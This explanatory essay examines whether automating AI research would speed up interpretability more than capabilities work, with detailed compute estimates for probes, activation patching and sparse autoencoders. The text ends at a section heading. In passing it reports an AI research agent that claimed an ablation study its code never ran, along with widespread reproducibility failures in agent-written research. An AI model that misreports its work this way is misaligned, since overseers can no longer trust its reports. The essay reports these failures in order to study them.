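# Does Automated Interpretability Research Need Less Compute Than Automated Capabilities Research?

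## The claim and the background it needs

Interpretability research explains an AI model's behaviour from its inner workings. Capabilities research makes models more capable, or equally capable at lower cost. AI companies now use AI systems to do parts of their research and plan to have them do much more. If that continues, one field may speed up more than the other.

The usual argument is about compute, or computing power. Takeoff models, which estimate how fast AI would progress once AI systems do the research, have to account for a shortage of it. A company can run many copies of an AI researcher, but the experiments they design also need chips. Capabilities experiments usually train models, while many interpretability experiments only run a model that is already trained. It is therefore plausible that a shortage of chips might slow interpretability experiments less, though this inference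 takes more steps than it seems to.

### What researchers do with a model

A model, here, is a large language model: a program with billions of adjustable numbers, its weights, that takes in text and predicts what comes next. It handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it computes a long list of numbers at every layer, and such a list is an activation. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the step from one layer to the next as a sum:

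h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attn_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1)) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

Here h_ℓ stands for the activations after layer ℓ. Attn is the attention module, which moves information between tokens. MLP is a small network that processes each token separately, and its input is h′_ℓ, the activations after attention has added its output. Each layer adds its output to the activations it receives. A researcher can therefore read the activations at any layer, or change them there and see how the change affects later layers.

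A forward pass is one run of the model over an input, and it doesn't change the weights. A training run repeats forward passes over very large amounts of text and follows them with backward passes, which calculate how each weight should change to improve the prediction. After training, the weights stay fixed, and researchers can run the model repeatedly.

Interpretability researchers often use three tools. A probe is a simple classifier trained on stored activations to detect one property, such as the grammatical role of a word or the presence of deceptive reasoning. A steering vector is a direction, written as a list of numbers, that a researcher adds to the activations while the model runs to push its behaviour one way. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that approximates an activation as a weighted sum of entries from a large learned dictionary, h ≈ Σ α_i φ_i, where nearly all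 the weights α_i are zero. Many of the entries φ_i, which researchers call features, match recognisable concepts. In April 2025, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that the company had found over 30 million features in one medium-sized model, and that even a small model may hold a billion concepts or more. Researchers must train an SAE before they can use it, and this can take a lot of compute.

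Some interpretability experiments need very little compute. In one beginner's exercise, the student runs GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, on 32 cheerful prompts and 32 sad ones, averages the activations at a middle layer for each group, and subtracts one average from the other. The difference is a steering vector for happiness. The student adds this vector to the model's activations while it generates text, then asks a second model to rate how happy the text sounds. Building the vector takes 64 short forward passes and doesn't change the model's weights. Testing whether a new layer design improves language models takes more compute, because the researcher must train one model with the design and one without, then compare them.

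### The argument in five steps

Written out, the inference goes like this:

1. AI systems that do research make research labour abundant.
2. Once labour is abundant, the supply of compute for experiments limits progress.
3. Capabilities experiments usually need training runs, which use a lot of compute.
4. Many interpretability experiments need only forward passes on a model whose weights stay fixed.
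5. So automation should speed up interpretability research more than capabilities research.

Premise 1 already holds for some research tasks, but not yet for whole projects. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents now finish 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, with no human help. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, gave agents the much more open-ended task of inventing a training technique as good as one in a recent human-written paper that the models had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gains, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of processor time. Agents did far better when the goal came with a score. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had them look for ways to train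 faults such as deception and sycophancy out of a model. Across ten such faults, the agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. The five-step argument is about a time when AI systems can manage open-ended projects too.

Even then the labour will need compute, because AI researchers run on chips. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats the stock of compute as a source of labour because copies of a frontier model run on it. This researcher inference compute is separate from experiment compute, which runs the tests the researchers design. The paper leaves experiment compute out of its model but grants that it could be a strong complement to labour, meaning that extra labour achieves little without more experiment compute.

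That possibility is premise 2. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, counts it among the strongest objections to a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve AI algorithms and progress accelerates with no new hardware. If progress takes compute-heavy experiments, though, there may be a point past which more and better researchers cannot speed it up without more chips.

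The strength of premise 3 depends on the size of the training runs. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, considers the central question to be whether improvements found on small models carry over to large ones. If the most important advances only show their value at large scale, researchers need large runs, and compute could hold back a fast takeoff. If small runs are a good guide, capabilities experiments still involve training but need little compute. Some capabilities work involves no training. People who write the software that lets a model use tools, or who make a finished model cheaper to run, can test their ideas on fixed weights, as interpretability researchers do.

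The conclusion also depends on a seldom-stated assumption that nothing else limits interpretability research as much as compute limits capabilities research. A lack of good ideas, or of people able to check the results, might do so. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper at the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, disputes a related assumption about alignment research, the wider effort to make AI systems act as people intend. That assumption is that a lack of AI capability is what limits alignment research, so the research will speed up as models improve. If structural barriers matter more, as the paper argues, then experiments that need little compute and capable agents may both fail to deliver the speedup.

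### Cheaper, less compute-bound, automated sooner

People who make this argument tend to conflate three claims about interpretability compared with capabilities research: that its experiments need less compute, that the field is less limited by compute, and that AI systems will take it over earlier. Any one of these could be true while the others are false.

The amount of compute is the easiest part of the claim to check. This requires counting the computing operations in comparable experiments from each field, and being careful about which experiments count as comparable. Barez and colleagues call mechanistic interpretability, the part of the field that looks for the causes of behaviour inside the network, "computationally intensive", but they are comparing it with behavioural tests, which use only a model's outputs. A method can easily need more compute than a behavioural test and far less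 than a training run.

A field is compute-bound if more research labour adds little unless experiment compute grows too. The compute needed per experiment is not enough to tell whether a field is compute-bound, because compute budgets differ too. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), an economic model of an AI company, starts from an allocation of 50% of compute to capabilities research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. If interpretability received the whole safety share and its experiments needed a tenth as much compute as capabilities experiments, both fields could run the same number. If its experiments needed a hundredth as much, interpretability could run ten times as many. The number of experiments is only part of the matter, though, because whether a field is compute-bound depends on how well extra thought can replace extra experiments. Evidence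 on that has to come from how research output responds when labour or compute changes.

In *I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI*, an interpretability researcher first estimated that six to twelve months of improvements to tools for AI agents could speed up work on parameter decomposition, a way of splitting a network's weights into understandable parts, by a factor of 3 to 5 over its pace a year earlier. Two months later the estimate was 1.5 to 2. The team had moved from toy models to real ones, and batches of runs that used to finish in under an hour now took more than three hours. The results had also become harder to evaluate, so longer runs explain only part of the drop. This is one person's guess about one agenda, but it is a case where waiting for training reduces how much automation can speed up interpretability work.

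When a field will be automated is a separate question, which depends on whether AI systems can do the tasks and whether anyone can tell a good result from a bad one. Chen and colleagues built agents that trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one processor in each trial. That work was automated early despite the training it required, and the agents succeeded because public benchmarks gave every method a score. An experiment that needs only forward passes may be automated much later if its outcome is a diagram that two experts read differently.

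### Who has said what

The oldest part of the argument is about what interpretability studies. In February 2023 the researcher Neel Nanda told the podcast AXRP (2023) that the core of the field, for him, was taking a single model checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) and understanding it, however much time and effort that took. He allowed that understanding some things might also require watching the model train. This is premise 4 with its exception, though Nanda was not making a point about automation.

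Around the same time, newcomers generally knew that the field was cheap to enter. A beginner could load GPT-2 Small in a free online notebook and have results within minutes. But training a language model, or running one over more than 100 million tokens, required serious hardware.

In 2025, while recruiting, Amodei called interpretability a natural fit for academics and independent researchers because "many parts of it can be studied without needing huge computational resources". That claim does not cover the whole field. His own company was searching for tens of millions of features in commercial models, which a lone academic could not have replicated.

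Chenhao Tan, a computer scientist at the University of Chicago, brought automation into the discussion with a November 2025 talk, *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tan, 2025). He called the field a "dream problem" for research agents. Most of its experiments run entirely on a computer and need only a model and some compute. Its findings can be tested causally. If a researcher says that a component produces a behaviour, an agent can switch the component off and see whether the behaviour goes away. The software toolkits already exist. Tan said that general coding agents would look for a circuit, a set of components that together carry out a task, if a user simply told them to.

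Only the first of those reasons concerns compute, and Tan did not rely on it. He added that mechanistic interpretability "is not free" and that agents would need to learn how to allocate resources. He thought the bottleneck in 2025 had moved from running experiments to reviewing and trusting the agents that ran them. One agent had reported an ablation study, the switching-off test just described, but its code contained no such test.

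His group then measured the problem in *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026). They chose mechanistic interpretability as a testbed because a reviewer can check its claims directly, by rerunning the experiments and trying the analysis on new models or inputs. They examined 30 research outputs, 20 by agents and 10 by humans, and found at least one reproducibility failure in over 90% of them. The ease of testing that Tan praised is real, but testing still takes skilled people's time, with human experts needing 2.2 hours on average to evaluate one output.

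None of the three made the whole five-step argument, which is part of a dispute about research priorities. Some alignment researchers say that people should work on something other than fundamental interpretability, because it needs decades to produce useful results and AI systems will automate AI research within years. Others reply that automation would compress decades of research time into months for both interpretability and capabilities, and perhaps more so for interpretability because it depends less on hardware.

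### Why the order matters

Suppose that AI speeds up capabilities research tenfold, so that one year brings as much progress as ten used to. Suppose also that alignment research doesn't speed up until two years later, because it depends on new concepts and has few clear signals of success. By then, models will have changed as much as they did between 2015 and 2025, and the methods for understanding them will be far behind.

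Suppose instead that AI systems become useful in many research areas at once, but capabilities progress depends on ever larger amounts of compute, so extra labour does little to speed it up. Extra labour does help safety research, and researchers solve central problems in alignment theory and mechanistic interpretability. When AI finally accelerates capabilities two years later, the safety work is already available. This second future is safer, and it's the one premises 2 to 4 suggest.

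An early start also has a lasting effect. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, safety knowledge reduces every later hazard, so what researchers learn before the dangerous period helps throughout it. Amodei described a race between interpretability and model intelligence. In April 2025 he bet that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced models within five to ten years, but he thought AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. On those dates, such AI would arrive before interpretability could reliably diagnose it, unless something speeds up interpretability more than everything else.

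Automation can help only so much here, because the extra decades of research time would go to the AI systems, not to the people who oversee them. Those people would still have only calendar months to decide which questions to ask and to understand enough of the answers to act on them.

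## Counting the compute in single experiments

Compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Two rules of thumb estimate the compute needed for most things researchers do with a language model. If the model uses N parameters (weights) on each token, a forward pass over D tokens takes about 2ND FLOP, and training on D tokens takes about 6ND.

So training a model on a token takes only three times as much compute as running the model on it. Training runs use a lot of compute mostly because they go through trillions of tokens. An interpretability experiment also uses a lot of compute if it runs the model on enough text, or on the same text enough times.

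### The two rules and where they fail

A forward pass consists mostly of multiplying activations by matrices of weights. Each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, so the forward pass takes 2N operations per token. The backward pass needs two matrix multiplications for every one in the forward pass. One calculates how the prediction error would change with the layer's weights, and the other calculates how it would change with the layer's inputs, which is used in the previous layer's backward pass. Each takes as much compute as the forward multiplication, so the backward pass adds 4N and the total is 6N. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, derives this matrix by matrix, and EleutherAI, a group that trains open models, splits the total in the same way. Epoch AI lists some exceptions. The first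 layer has no earlier layer to pass anything back to, so its backward pass takes only as much compute as its forward pass, and in very small batches the weight update adds noticeable compute.

N counts only active parameters because many large models are mixtures of experts. Each layer of such a model holds many alternative blocks and sends each token through a few of them. The unused blocks add nothing to the FLOP count, though they still take up memory.

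Take a hypothetical model with N = 10^11 active parameters, trained on D = 10^13 tokens. Training it takes 6 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 6×10^24 FLOP. Assume also that it has 80 layers and that each activation is a list of 10,000 numbers, which is about right for a model of this size.

Both rules ignore the work that attention does in comparing each token with the ones before it, and this grows with the length of the text. *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (2026) has a fuller formula for the cost of a token with L tokens of context:

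f(L) = 2N + 4 × (layers) × (heads per layer) × (size of each head) × L

In the hypothetical model, the second term is about 3.2 million FLOP per token of context. It adds less than 1% to the compute for a 1,000-token prompt, but at 62,500 tokens of context it equals the first term. In a 200,000-token transcript from an AI agent, the average token has 100,000 others before it, so a forward pass over the transcript takes about 2.6 times as much compute as 2ND predicts.

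Reinforcement learning breaks the 6ND rule in a different way. The model first writes answers, then trains on some or all of them after a grader has scored them. If it writes four tokens for every one it trains on, the compute per training token is 4 × 2N + 6N = 14N, more than double the 6N that the rule gives. The chips also work less efficiently while the model writes, because it writes one token at a time and the chips spend much of that time waiting for data from memory. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) allows for this by assuming that reinforcement learning uses a smaller fraction of a chip's peak speed than pretraining does.

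### Probes and steering vectors

A researcher training a probe on the hypothetical model might run the model on 10,000 prompts of 1,000 tokens each and save the activations. Processing these 10^7 tokens takes 2×10^18 FLOP. Fitting a linear probe with 100 passes over all ten million saved activations takes only about 6×10^13 FLOP, roughly 30,000 times less than collecting them.

The experiment takes more compute if the researcher needs the model's own answers. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), generating the answers uses the most compute, with up to 4,096 new tokens for each maths solution. At about that length, 10,000 answers from the hypothetical model would add 8×10^18 FLOP. The researcher generates them only once for each model and dataset, because later probes can reuse the same activations.

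A probe takes even less compute on a model already in service because, as *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) points out, the model computes its activations anyway while it answers users. By the formulas in *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026), a probe that reads only the last token would then take 20,000 FLOP per conversation on the hypothetical model. A separate monitoring model with a billion parameters would use 2×10^12 FLOP to read the same 1,000 tokens. The advantage disappears if the probe has to read text that another model wrote, since the large model must then make an extra forward pass over it.

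Most of the compute for steering vectors goes to testing them. The beginner's exercise on GPT-2 Small built its vector from 64 short prompts. Running 64 prompts of 20 tokens through the hypothetical model would take under 3×10^14 FLOP. Suppose the researcher then tries ten strengths of the vector and generates 1,000 answers of 500 tokens at each. That takes 10^18 FLOP, and a grading model of the same size uses another 10^18 to read the answers. Repeating the test at all 80 layers brings the total to 1.6×10^20 FLOP.

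### A fair comparison

The hypothetical model's training run uses three million times as much compute as the probe. That ratio makes interpretability's compute needs look far too small by comparison, because hardly any capabilities experiment is a full training run. Denain and Wu estimate that the final training runs of released models accounted for about 10% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024, 12% at the Chinese company Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax. The rest went to experiments at various scales, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research.

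A more typical capabilities experiment is a pretraining test of one design change on a small model. Training a model with 10^9 parameters on 2×10^10 tokens takes 1.2×10^20 FLOP, only 60 times as much compute as the probe.

Real tests are often somewhat larger. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* describes how the company developed SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion parameters. In the standard test, the team trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 45 billion tokens, which took about 3×10^20 FLOP. Other tests trained the full 3-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens, which took 1.8×10^21 FLOP. The team ran over 100 tests, which together took about 115,000 chip-hours, compared with 276,000 for the main run. The standard test took a day and a half on eight H100 chips, so each chip did roughly 10^18 FLOP an hour. At that rate, the hypothetical probe would take two chip-hours and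 the small pretraining test would take 120.

Published innovations have come from experiments of similar size. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) reports a total of only 4×10^19 FLOP for the experiments behind the original transformer, the design that nearly all language models now use. Barnett catalogued 36 pretraining innovations used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and found that researchers could have developed about half of them with less compute than it took to train GPT-2. His totals cover only the experiments in the papers that introduced each idea, not failed attempts or later checks at larger scale, so the real totals were higher.

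The factor of 60 depends on comparing models of very different sizes. Collecting the same activations from the 10^9-parameter model would take 2×10^16 FLOP, 6,000 times less than training it. But a capabilities researcher can often use a small model and hope the result carries over, while someone who wants to know whether a frontier model is deceiving its users usually has to run the frontier model.

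### Activation patching

Activation patching is a standard way to find out which parts of a model cause a behaviour. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP\**, use a pair of prompts in which the model has to name a city's country. One prompt gives Barcelona and the other Beijing. The procedure goes like this:

1. Run the model on the Beijing prompt and save its activations.
2. Run it on the Barcelona prompt, but at one layer and one token position replace the activation with the saved one.
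3. Measure how much less likely the model has become to answer "Spain".
4. Repeat for every other layer and position.

If the probability of "Spain" falls sharply, the model was relying on what it had stored at that place.

Each replacement needs its own forward pass. On a 500-token prompt, the hypothetical model has 80 × 500 = 40,000 places to test. One pass takes 10^14 FLOP, so the sweep takes 4×10^18 FLOP for one prompt and 4×10^20 FLOP for 100 prompts. The 100-prompt sweep uses more than three times as much compute as the small pretraining test, even though it changes no weights.

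A careful programmer can reduce this by reusing whatever a replacement doesn't affect from the original run. A replacement affects only later layers, at the same and later positions, so on average about a quarter of the work remains, or 10^20 FLOP. Shorter prompts help more, because the number of places and the compute for each pass both grow with length. With 20-token prompts, the full sweep takes about 6×10^17 FLOP, less than the probe. Kramár and colleagues note that researchers who patch whole layers usually do so on short prompts, where compute isn't a problem.

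The compute required becomes excessive when the components are small. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron positions in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, for one 1,024-token prompt. By the 2ND rule, testing them all would take about 4×10^23 FLOP, or a fifteenth of the compute needed to train the hypothetical model.

### Attribution patching and what it gives up

Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once. Write a for the original activation at some place, a′ for its replacement, and M for the score of interest, such as the log-probability of "Spain". The estimate is

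effect ≈ (a′ − a) · ∂M/∂a

The derivative ∂M/∂a is the rate at which the score changes as the activation changes. One backward pass gives it for every place in the model. The method therefore needs two forward passes, one for each prompt, and one backward pass. On the hypothetical model this costs 10^14 + 10^14 + 2×10^14 = 4×10^14 FLOP per prompt, or 4×10^16 for 100 prompts, which is 10,000 times less than the full sweep. (The weights stay fixed, so software that skips their half of the backward pass needs only 3×10^16.)

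The estimate assumes that the score changes in a straight line as the activation moves from a to a′, and often it doesn't. Kramár and colleagues found two common ways the estimate can miss an important component. Attention can be so concentrated on one token that a small change has no effect but a large one does. A component can also affect the output by two routes that nearly cancel, so a small error in estimating one route hides the whole effect.

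The loss of accuracy can be large. In an early test in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), the estimated effects of connections between components matched the true effects only weakly, with an R² of 0.27 (1 would be a perfect fit). Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, tested 14 combinations of model and task, with models of up to 9 billion parameters. For the five most important components, the average error was between 7% and 69% of the range of true effects. In GPT-2, one attention head ranked 7th by true effect but 27th by estimated effect.

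When the method overrates a place, the mistake takes little compute to correct. The researcher tests the highest-scoring places with real patching and discards those that fail. Checking the top 100 places on each of 100 prompts takes 10^18 FLOP on the hypothetical model, which is still half as much as the probe. But a place that the method underrates is never tested, and finding it would take the exhaustive sweep that the researcher was trying to avoid.

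Better estimates take more compute, but far less than that sweep. Zhang and Wang add a second-order correction, which accounts for how the slope changes and needs one more backward pass. On one task it cut the error from 7.4% to 0.6%, but on a factual-recall task with an 8-billion-parameter model the error fell only from 53% to 51%. On models with 8 billion parameters or more, the correction took between 2.4 and 28.7 chip-hours per task, against about 25 chip-days for an older method that follows the change in many small steps. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) patches a small sample of components exactly and uses the errors in their estimates to adjust the other estimates. On a 9-billion-parameter model, this reduced error by 17 to 26% compared with using the same compute to check the largest estimates.

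These corrections may help less in the hypothetical sweep, which replaces the whole activation at a layer. Kramár and colleagues cite Neel Nanda's suggestion that attribution patching may do worse on such large pieces, since a bigger change is less likely to have a linear effect. A researcher who wants reliable answers about a frontier model may therefore need to run more actual patching than the 4×10^16 figure implies.

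### Costs that a FLOP count misses

Researchers need enough chips to hold a model before they can run it. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 10^11 parameters takes up 200 GB, so it needs at least three chips with 80 GB of memory each. A mixture of experts that uses as many parameters on each token needs many more chips, because they must hold all its other parameters too. Kimi K2, for example, has a trillion parameters and uses 32 billion of them on each token. If the hypothetical model had the same proportions, it would take up about 6 TB and fill nearly 80 chips, so a university group with eight chips couldn't load it. Reserving those 80 chips for an eight-hour day of exploratory work uses over 600 chip-hours, five times as many as the small pretraining test, even if the chips sit idle while the researcher thinks. Several researchers can share one copy, and AI researchers could keep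 it busy around the clock.

Attribution patching needs extra memory too, because the backward pass uses intermediate values from the forward pass. By the textbook's estimate of about 20 saved values per activation entry, one 500-token prompt would need 16 GB on the hypothetical model. Software can reduce this by recomputing some values instead of storing them, but that takes more FLOP.

Storing activations on disk quickly becomes a problem. *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (2026) puts the storage for one type of activation at about 2 GB for 1,500 tokens across 80 layers. For the hypothetical probe, storing every token at every layer would take 16 TB. Storing every token at a single layer would take 200 GB, and storing only the last token of each prompt at that layer would take 200 MB.

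Even with small models, researchers have to choose which data to keep. In *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition* (2026), which uses models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, one detector of false answers needs over 500 GB of stored activations for a single question-answering dataset. The paper's own method needs about 30 GB, and a third detector stores nothing and recomputes what it needs. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026), a study of a 24-layer model, used 2 TB of storage, mostly for running totals. It stored each prompt's neuron activations for only 31 of its test concepts, which took 147 GB. Storing them for every test concept would have taken 890 GB. Reading the files back also takes time, and in *Relative Representations* it takes longer than fitting the probes.

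Agent transcripts increase both storage and compute. One 200,000-token transcript from the hypothetical model produces 320 GB of activations of a single type. Running the model over 1,000 such transcripts takes about 10^20 FLOP, including attention, which is nearly as much as the small pretraining test. Interpretability experiments on how agents behave over long tasks therefore need a lot of compute, even when they involve no training.

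Training sparse autoencoders adds to the bill, and so does fine-tuning the model under study, which some interpretability projects do at the 6ND rate.

### Capabilities work that trains nothing

Capabilities work on fixed weights can use almost as little compute as a probe. One example is work on agent scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it use tools. Forethought lists scaffolding among the ways to improve AI that might avoid compute-heavy experiments. To test a new scaffold or set of instructions, a researcher runs the agent on a benchmark and counts its successes. With 500 tasks of 50,000 tokens each, this takes about 7×10^18 FLOP on the hypothetical model, including attention. That is a few times more than the probe and 17 times less than the small pretraining test.

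Another example is getting better answers from a model that is already trained. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) has the model repeatedly rewrite blocks of its answer, and guides the rewriting with readings from the model's intermediate layers, a technique borrowed from interpretability. The number of tokens generated grows with the square of the answer's length. With 2,000-token answers, 200-token blocks and ten rewrites per block, the method would generate on the order of 100 times as many tokens as an ordinary answer. Running it on 500 problems would take about 2×10^19 FLOP.

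Efficiency methods can also take little compute to test. *Calibration-Free Early Stopping* tries to save compute by ending a model's reasoning early, and tests this by asking the model for an answer at intervals. These extra questions used between 43 and 83% as much compute as the original reasoning. In Barnett's catalogue, 9 of the 36 innovations used negligible FLOP. Many of these were faster ways of doing the same calculation, so testing them didn't require training a model to check that it was as good. Some, such as methods for spreading work over many chips, did need a lot of hardware for a short time.

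The costs for the hypothetical model overlap a good deal between the two fields:

| Experiment | FLOP | Relative to the small pretraining test |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching, 100 prompts of 500 tokens | 4×10^16 | 1/3,000 |
| Probe, 10,000 prompts of 1,000 tokens | 2×10^18 | 1/60 |
| Steering vector, one layer | 2×10^18 | 1/60 |
| Agent scaffold, 500 tasks | 7×10^18 | 1/17 |
| Activations from 1,000 long agent transcripts | 10^20 | 0.9 |
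| Small pretraining test | 1.2×10^20 | 1 |
| Steering vector, all 80 layers | 1.6×10^20 | 1.3 |
| Full activation patching, 100 prompts of 500 tokens | 4×10^20 | 3.3 |
| Pretraining test at 1% of the full run | 6×10^22 | 500 |
| Full training run | 6×10^24 | 50,000 |

### Why some capabilities tests have to be large

Only the last two experiments in the table use far more compute than anything in interpretability. Capabilities researchers run tests near frontier scale because small tests can mislead them about which ideas matter.

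Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small models with and without various past innovations. Most innovations saved about the same proportion of compute at every model size tested, usually less than half. But the advantage of transformers over LSTMs, an older type of network, grew from about 8-fold to 29-fold as the team trained the models to a higher standard. Extrapolating to the training runs of 2023, the team estimated a 352-fold gain, excluding later improvements. A laboratory that tested transformers only on tiny models would have seen a useful improvement but missed most of its value.

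The extrapolation is long, since their largest models had 29 million parameters. If it's right, though, a shortage of compute makes it harder to recognise the best ideas as well as to use them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) similarly suggests that, in automated research, a sudden improvement in algorithms may achieve little until a company has enough training compute to exploit it. The paper adds that AI researchers confined to a fixed amount of compute might instead find algorithms that suit small runs.

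In the experience of Hugging Face's engineers, a change that hurts a small model can safely be ruled out for a large one, but a change that helps needs a longer test on a model closer to the final size. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility that some algorithms make small models worse and large ones better. If so, ruling out every change that hurts a small model would discard good ideas. Researchers still disagree about how many near-frontier tests progress requires.

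Barnett found that, among innovations that needed a meaningful amount of compute, the FLOP used in the experiments behind them rose about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued to 2028, the median would reach 10^24 FLOP, nearly 10,000 times the small pretraining test. Frontier models will be larger by then too, but the compute needed for a probe rises only in proportion to N, so a model with ten times as many active parameters would need 2×10^19 FLOP for the same 10,000 prompts.

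## Adding the cost of tools trained on a frontier model

A probe predicts one property from an activation, so fitting it takes almost no compute. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) reconstructs the whole activation from a dictionary that may hold millions of entries. Training one on a frontier model can use more compute than a hundred small pretraining tests, even though the model's weights never change.

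### Training a sparse autoencoder

An SAE has two parts, an encoder and a decoder. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, write them as

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Here x is an activation with d numbers, and f is a list of M scores, one for each dictionary entry. The function σ sets any score below a learned threshold to zero. The decoder then forms the weighted sum x̂. The training loss is the squared error between x and x̂ plus a penalty for each non-zero score. A heavier penalty gives a sparser but less accurate description. Researchers don't know in advance which penalty will be most useful, so they often train with several.

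The procedure goes like this:

1. Run the model over billions of tokens of text. Save the activations to disk, or pass them straight to the SAE.
2. Shuffle the activations so that each batch mixes many texts.
3. For each batch, calculate the error and the penalty, and adjust the encoder and decoder to reduce them.
4. Repeat for every layer, dictionary size and level of sparsity.

Step 1 takes 2ND FLOP, and a single pass supplies activations for every layer. In step 3, the encoder and decoder have dM weights each. Training takes 6 FLOP per weight per token, as it does for a language model, so each SAE adds 12dM per token:

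total FLOP ≈ 2ND + (number of SAEs) × 12dMD

This estimate is slightly too high, because the encoder has no earlier layer to pass gradients back to, but it agrees well with a measurement. Lieberum and colleagues trained an SAE with 131,000 entries on Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model, and eight of Google's TPU v3 chips processed a batch of 4,096 activations in 45 milliseconds. The formula gives 2.3×10^13 FLOP for the batch, which is 52% of what those chips could do in that time at peak speed, compared with the 50.8% the team reported.

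For the hypothetical model, d = 10^4. Suppose a researcher trains dictionaries of M = 10^7 entries on 10^10 tokens. Running the model on those tokens takes 2×10^21 FLOP. Fitting one SAE takes 12 × 10^4 × 10^7 × 10^10 = 1.2×10^22 FLOP, as much as 100 small pretraining tests. Fitting one for each of the 80 layers brings the total to about 10^24 FLOP, or 16% of the compute used to train the model. At 10^18 FLOP per chip-hour, that is nearly a million chip-hours, about two and a half times what Hugging Face used for all its SmolLM3 tests and the main run together.

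The total is so high because each SAE has few layers but is very wide. Each one here has 2×10^11 weights, twice as many as the model uses on a token. Together, the 80 SAEs have 160 times as many. Training them takes less compute than training the model did only because they train on a thousandth as many tokens. Saving all the activations at two bytes per number would take 16 petabytes.

The dictionary entries also have no names, so someone has to look at the texts that activate each entry most strongly and work out what they have in common. Researchers now usually give this job to a language model. If a model as large as the hypothetical one reads 2,000 tokens for each of the 800 million entries, labelling adds 3×10^23 FLOP, equal to a third of the training compute. A smaller model could do it with less compute.

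### What changes the bill

The 16% depends heavily on choices that researchers can make differently. With 10^10 tokens in every case, and before any labelling, the range looks like this:

| SAEs on the hypothetical model | FLOP | Share of the model's training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 layer, 10^7 entries | 1.4×10^22 | 0.2% |
| 4 layers, 10^7 entries | 5×10^22 | 0.8% |
| 80 layers, 10^5 entries | 1.2×10^22 | 0.2% |
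| 80 layers, 10^6 entries | 10^23 | 1.6% |
| 80 layers, 10^7 entries | 10^24 | 16% |
| 80 layers, 10^7 entries, ideal sparse kernels | 1.6×10^23 | 2.7% |
| 80 layers, 10^8 entries | 10^25 | 160% |

Sparse kernels are routines that skip multiplications by zero. If only 100 of the ten million scores are non-zero for a given activation, the decoder needs to use and update only 100 of its entries. The encoder must still calculate all ten million scores to find the non-zero ones, which takes 2dM FLOP. Sparse kernels can therefore cut the FLOP by at most a factor of six. The saving in time is usually smaller, because chips are less efficient when they fetch data scattered across memory.

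Dictionary size affects the cost more than anything else in the table, and nobody knows what size is enough. Amodei estimates that even a small model may hold a billion concepts, which would imply far larger dictionaries than the ones here. Training a dictionary with a billion entries at a single layer of the hypothetical model would take 1.2×10^24 FLOP without sparse kernels, more than the whole 80-layer suite. Larger dictionaries also tend to need more training text. Lieberum and colleagues used 4 billion tokens for SAEs with 16,000 entries and 16 billion for those with a million.

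Some evidence suggests that the dictionaries of 2024 left out a lot. When a researcher replaces a model's real activation with an SAE's approximation, the model gets worse at predicting text. Bushnaq (2024) estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that the best SAEs of the time, inserted at one layer, typically made a model about as bad as one trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the compute. Neel Nanda broadly agreed but replied that it is difficult to convert the error into compute. He also expected SAEs to be useful despite the error. An incomplete dictionary may well be enough for finding out which topics a model is thinking about, but it's a bigger problem for someone who wants to rule out that the model is planning something.

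Reducing that error also takes more compute. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a few SAEs end to end. They ran the language model with the SAE's approximation in place, compared its predictions with the original model's, and sent gradients back through the model to the SAE. The model's weights stay fixed, but the two forward passes and the backward pass can together take up to 6N FLOP per token, as much as training the model on that token.

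### Google DeepMind's two suites

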